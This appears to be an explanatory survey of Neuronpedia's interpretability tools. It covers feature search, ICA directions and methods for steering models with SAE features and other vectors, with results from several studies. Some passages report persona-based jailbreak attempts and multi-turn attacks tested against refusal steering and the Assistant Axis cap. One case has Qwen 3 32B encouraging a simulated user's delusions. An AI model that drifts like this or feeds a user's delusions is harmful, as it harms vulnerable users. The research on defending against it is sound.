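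Researchers can use the programming interface for larger jobs. A request for a feature, such as number 4232 in the source 3-gemmascope-att-16k of Gemma 2 2B, returns a record with the same data as the feature page, including the labels and the example texts with their activations. Neuronpedia's inference server, the software behind the live tools, can also process texts in batches, return a feature's raw vector, and list the features in the same SAE whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it. When a concept is split over several features, a researcher who has found one of them can use this list to look for the others without relying on labels.

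The interface limits the number of requests, and fetching a whole source one feature at a time would strain the server. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* page therefore offers complete downloads for some SAEs. Researchers can ask for others by email, and the team can usually supply them within 48 hours.

These downloads contain only a sample of each feature's activity. In March 2025 the public data included more than 3 billion activations, as Lin reports, or about 50 for each of the 60 million features. The example settings in Neuronpedia's code run about 3.1 million tokens through a model to build its feature pages. The audio-calibration feature, with a density of 0.044%, would fire on roughly 1,400 of those tokens. The exports are therefore well suited to comparing labels or studying typical examples, but to find out how often a label fails, a researcher usually has to run the model on new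 text, as Lin did with the Scrabble words.

A private copy of the site starts with an empty database. Importing a single source can take up to an hour, and the import page does not check whether the data is complete. Building pages for a new SAE takes half an hour to a few hours, and only Neuronpedia's team can add them to the public collection.

### Searching neurons and other directions

On 9 November 2026 the site released data on 8.6 million MLP neurons and 1.3 million explanations from community researchers. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* gives the number of models as nine, while its *Introduction* gives ten. The explanations cover at most about 15% of the neurons, so a label search that relied on them alone would miss the rest.

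The release came a few months after Arora and colleagues presented their case for neurons at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They used a simple grammar task, in which Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". For each unit, whether a neuron or an SAE feature, they estimated how much it contributed to the correct choice. They kept the units with the largest contributions, replaced the activations of all the others with their averages, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

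$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the chosen units intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit averaged. If the right verb is "are" and $m$ is 4 for $M$, 0 for $\varnothing$ and 3.6 for $C$, the faithfulness is 0.9.

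About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score, matching SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the MLP block's output instead of its hidden units. Switching to the hidden units reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. A better method of estimating each unit's contribution eliminated the remaining difference between neurons and SAE features.

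The result concerns how few units a task needs, not how easily people can understand them. Paulo and colleagues had earlier found SAE features much easier to interpret than neurons. But Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the neurons' activations altered the model's top answer in the expected way. They concede that such circuits still contain too many neurons for people to interpret easily.

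The November release also included ICA Lens, which needs neither neurons nor a trained dictionary. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, use independent component analysis, a classical statistical method. If you measure a model's activations along a random direction, the values roughly follow a bell curve, because many unrelated things add up. Along a direction that stands for one concept, most values should be close to zero and a few very large. Excess kurtosis measures this difference:

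$$\kappa = \frac{E[(y - \mu)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

Here $y$ is the value along the direction, $\mu$ its mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. For a bell curve $\kappa$ is 0, and rare, large values raise it. The method searches for a compact set of directions whose values are as far from a bell curve as possible.

The ICA directions overlap only partly with SAE features. In a sentence about a bank, the SAE features mostly peaked on one token or a short phrase, while the ICA directions responded more smoothly across related words such as "deposit", "withdraw" and "cash". In tests on three small models, Liu and Han found ICA competitive with public SAEs when a probe could use only a few directions. ICA was also better than SAEs at removing one concept without disturbing others when few directions were removed. Removing 500 disturbed other concepts more, because 500 is a large share of all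 the ICA directions.

Liu and Han also test their labels on new sentences. After reading a direction's top examples, an annotator writes sentences that should activate it and closely matched ones that should not, then revises the label if the scores don't fit.

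## Steering a model with a feature

Steering directly tests how a feature affects the model's answers, which a label's score doesn't show. The best-known example is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024. It kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, and sometimes answered as if it were the bridge. Neuronpedia lets visitors use features to steer open models in the same way.

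### Using the tool

According to Neuronpedia's *Steering* documentation, the visitor chooses a model, then finds a feature by searching the labels or entering its source and number. A slider sets the strength, where positive values add the feature and negative values remove it. The visitor then sends a message and sees the default and steered models' replies side by side. Other settings control the length and randomness of the replies, and a fixed seed makes a result repeatable.

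Signed-in users can also upload their own vectors. For example, a user could average a model's activations over texts about dinosaurs and subtract the average over other texts, or use the direction that a probe has learned. The user specifies the model, the layer, the point within the layer and a default strength, and the vector then gets its own page, as a feature does.

### Four ways to change an activation

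Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude by clamping, which fixes a feature's activation at a chosen value. If feature $i$ has the activation $f_i$ and the feature vector $d$, clamping it to $c$ changes the model's activation vector $x$ to

$$x' = x + (c - f_i)\,d$$

Neuronpedia's default method, Simple Additive, ignores the feature's current activation and adds the same amount on every token:

$$x' = x + s\,d$$

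If a feature's activation varies between 0 and 8 over a sentence, clamping it to 10 makes it 10 on every token, while adding 10 produces values from 10 to 18.

The site has two other methods. Orthogonal Decomp splits $x$ into a part along the vector and a part perpendicular to it, and multiplies only the first part by the strength. Projection Cap limits how far $x$ can extend along the vector. The table shows the result of applying each of the four methods to $x = (3, 4)$, with $d = (1, 0)$ and a feature activation of 3.

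| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping | Fix the activation at 10 | (10, 4) |
| Simple Additive | Add 2 | (5, 4) |
| Orthogonal Decomp | Multiply by 2 | (6, 4) |
| Projection Cap, as a ceiling | Allow at most 2 | (2, 4) |

The same strength can therefore have different effects. Under Simple Additive, a strength of 0 changes nothing. Under Orthogonal Decomp, 0 removes everything along the vector, and 1 changes nothing. The last two methods also use the length of $x$ along $d$, not the feature's activation. The length and the activation are both 3 in this example, but in a real model they usually differ because other features' vectors partly overlap with $d$.

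Projection Cap needs some care. According to the documentation, it stops the activations from going "past the strength", which sounds like a ceiling, and the Assistant Axis uses this method. But Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, define their cap as a floor:

$$x' = x - d \cdot \min(x \cdot d - \tau,\ 0)$$

If $x$ already extends further than $\tau$ along $d$, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. A floor of 2 leaves (3, 4) as it is, while a floor of 5 raises it to (5, 4). Replacing "min" with "max" turns the floor into a ceiling. The two descriptions are compatible if the vector is reversed, since a ceiling along $-d$ is a floor along $d$. Anyone using the method with their own vector should first check whether it sets a floor or a ceiling.

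### Finding the right strength

In the documentation's example request, Gemma 2 2B continues the sentence "The most iconic structure on Earth is" while being steered with feature 3124 in the source 20-gemmascope-res-16k. The strength is 38.5 and a separate multiplier is 4, so the site adds 154 times the feature vector. Gemma Scope's feature vectors have length one, so the added vector has a length of 154. That would be far too much for some other models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, where a typical activation vector at layer 15 has a length of only about 15.

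A weak push often has no visible effect because the model chooses among candidate words by how likely they are. If "the" is much more likely than "tower", it will still be more likely after a small boost to "tower". A very strong push makes the rest of the vector tiny by comparison. Adding 100 in the example above gives (103, 4), which points almost exactly along $d$. Later layers rescale the vector before they use it, which shrinks the 4 to almost nothing, and with it any information it held, such as the user's question or the grammar of the sentence. The model then tends to repeat the words that the feature promotes.

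*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows how steering strength changes a model's output, using a "hair" feature and a sentence that begins "She saw". At low strength, the model writes about a woman in black clothes. At the best strength, it writes about a girl in a crowd with messy hair. At high strength, it writes "hair" over and over.

The range of useful steering strengths can be narrow. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes a 2025 attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Eiffel Tower. The experimenters used Neuronpedia's label search to find feature 21,576 at layer 15, whose highest recorded activation was 4.77. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. But when they asked it for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect,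 and 11 made it clearly mention the tower.

They then measured the effect more systematically. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it mentioned the tower ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). They combined the grades with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any grade is zero:

$$H = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

In a search over 50 prompts, the best strength was about half the length of a typical activation vector at that layer, or about twice the feature's highest recorded activation. Anthropic had reported using five to ten times the highest activation, but strengths that high almost always produced gibberish in this search. On a larger set of 400 prompts, the best strength gave average grades of 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The overall score was 0.44, lower than any of the three grades,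 because many answers got a zero on at least one of them. An unsteered model told to mention the tower in every answer scored 1.67.

Clamping the feature at the same strength produced more mentions of the tower without lowering the other grades. Fluency improved when the experimenters also reduced the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.5 and applied a mild penalty of 1.1 for repeated tokens. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features, each with its own tuned strength, was only slightly better than steering one. Neuronpedia users can also lower the temperature and penalise repetition, but the site doesn't list clamping among its steering methods.

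### Comparing features with prompts and simpler vectors

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that Neuronpedia also hosts, compares steering methods over many concepts. Its main test set has 1,000 pairs, each matching a concept with an SAE feature from layer 20 or 31 of Gemma 2 9B. The model answers ten instructions for each concept, and a language model grades the answers on the same three criteria later used in the Eiffel Tower experiment. The highest possible score is 2.

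| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector learned from examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same rerun, only features with a high output score | 0.546 | 0.470 |

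SAE features did worse than even the simplest vector, the difference between two averages. Arad and colleagues argue that much of the problem comes from the choice of features. Researchers usually choose a feature by the texts that activate it, but some features mainly detect a pattern in the input and have little effect on the output. One feature at layer 8 activates on the word "primary", but when Arad and colleagues steered with it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school".

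To find features that do affect the output, they take the 20 tokens that a feature should promote most according to its vector, much like the top positive logits on a Neuronpedia page. They then give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and steer strongly with the feature. If $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked of those tokens, $r$ its rank among all tokens and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, the output score is the change in

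$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

between the normal and the steered model. The "primary" feature has an output score of 0.000005 and the "hair" feature one of 0.81. A feature rarely combines a high output score with a high input score, which measures how well the tokens that activate it match those it promotes. This is a problem for anyone who picks features by their labels, since most labels on the site describe what activates a feature.

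The improvement over AxBench's own figures is nearly threefold at layer 20 and slightly more at layer 31. But most of the improvement at layer 31 came from rerunning the experiment without the filter, which raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387. Removing the features with low output scores added only 0.083. Arad and colleagues think the difference between the two runs may come from the choice of instructions or from an unstable judge. The filter also seems to remove a concept if its feature scores too low, so the last row of the table probably covers an easier set of concepts than the others. There is still a good case for choosing features by their effect, particularly at layer 20, but that choice accounts for only part of the threefold improvement.

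Later work also found that the choice of feature matters, but disagreed about how to make it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports better steering on three models when features are chosen by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are often not the best ones for producing it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to LoRA's score on AxBench by using supervision to select and label the features. That is a large improvement, but LoRA's score in the table above is only a little over half that of prompting. Supervision also removes some of the appeal of SAEs, which find features without labeled data.

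### Unexpected results

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested Anthropic's claims about steering with Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs from Neuronpedia. They call their method clamping, but their setup multiplies the feature vector by the strength, as Simple Additive does. They reproduced the basic effect easily. When they added a coffee feature from layer 18 with a strength of 2, the model named coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink. With a strength of -2, it continued a sentence about a Swedish breakfast drink with "100% natural" instead of "100% Arabica coffee".

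Other features were less predictable. A feature labeled "references to coffee" at layer 29 actually responded to the letters "coff". Suppressing it in a sentence about a funeral made the model avoid "coffin" and use words like "casket". A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for coffee and health produced coffee at 5, tea at 6 and broken grammar at 8. A feature labeled as being about pigeons changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at every strength tested.

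These examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how often steering fails. Some may also be less strange than they look. Ronge and colleagues fixed the seed and used a temperature of 0.5, so a slight change in the probabilities could decide a close choice between baseball and soccer even if the tennis feature had nothing to do with soccer. Repeated runs with different seeds would help to check this. The "coff" feature is harder to dismiss, because what activates it and what it suppresses both suggest the same mistake in the label. Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few failures this easy to find are a concern if people want to rely on steering for safety.

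They also found that steering worked best with features in the middle layers and had little effect in late layers. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues, who found the highest output scores in late layers. The difference may be partly because activation vectors get longer in later layers, so the same strength is a relatively smaller push there, whereas Arad and colleagues scaled their push to the activations in the prompt. Features also get a higher output score for producing particular words, which probably favours features close to the output. On AxBench, where the answer also has to make sense and follow the instruction, Arad and colleagues' filtered features did better at layer 20 than at layer 31.

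### The cost to other abilities

Steering can also damage abilities that seem unrelated to the feature. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. They recorded which features fired while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, then clamped each candidate in turn to see which increased refusals. Feature 22,373 at the sixth layer worked best.

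Clamping it to 10 raised the refusal rate for unsafe prompts in one test set from 58% to 91%, and for safe prompts in the same set from 6% to 41%. Accuracy fell from 68.8% to 58.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and from 82.5% to 70.0% on school mathematics problems. At a clamp value of 12, accuracy fell to 36.0% on MMLU, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and to 35.6% on the mathematics problems.

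O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so accuracy fell because the steered model made more mistakes. On MMLU, it chose option C far too often. To see whether the damage was specific to refusal, they also steered with a feature for Western philosophy, and some scores fell even further. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

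A system prompt that told the model to consider safety had much smaller side effects. It reduced the average success rate of attacks spread over several messages from 56% to 29%, compared with 33% for the stronger clamp, and MMLU accuracy stayed at 68.0%. However, the clamp was better at preventing harmful answers to single prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggested steering only when a prompt looks risky, because constant steering also affects the many prompts that don't need it.

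### Steering without an SAE

By February 2026 Goodfire had withdrawn its service for steering with SAE features. Companies drop products for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about the method. Two of the steering tools that Neuronpedia added in 2026 use vectors from sources other than SAE features.

The first is the Assistant Axis, which Anthropic and Neuronpedia released as a demonstration in January. Lu and colleagues had models play up to 275 roles, such as a bard, a ghost or a consultant, and averaged the activations for each. They subtracted the average across all roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour. The resulting vector points towards the helpful assistant that companies train their models to be.

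They found that models drift away from this assistant in some conversations, especially those about the model's own consciousness or a user's emotional distress. In one test, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B encouraged a simulated user's growing delusions and told the user to see themselves as "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With the floor described above, the same user messages produced more careful answers. The floor acts on eight of the model's 64 layers. It is a form of the conditional steering that O'Brien and colleagues had suggested, because it affects a token only when that token's activations fall below the threshold.

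Lu and colleagues tested the floor on 1,100 attempts to get harmful answers by giving the model a different persona. The floor reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the combined score on four tests of ability. This is a much better trade-off than the one on Phi-3 Mini, but the models, attacks and vectors all differ, so the improvement can't be attributed to the floor alone. Neuronpedia's demonstration shows the default and capped versions of Llama 3.3 70B side by side. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues invite readers to try to break the capped version and concede that it is "not unbreakable of course" (*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, 2026).

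*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set on English text do not carry over to other languages. If a model's normal answers in some language lie below the English threshold, the cap will alter all of them, including the harmless ones.

The second tool, the Jacobian Lens, followed in July. It shows which concepts a model represents internally but has not written down. In Neuronpedia's example, a Qwen model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answers correctly without writing out any steps, and the lens shows "spiders" as the top concept while the model computes the answer. Users can also swap one concept for another. If the model uses "spider" to find the answer, replacing it with "ant" should change the answer from eight to six. Neuronpedia's team found that such swaps can easily alter smaller models too much,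 and that changing fewer layers gives the intended result.
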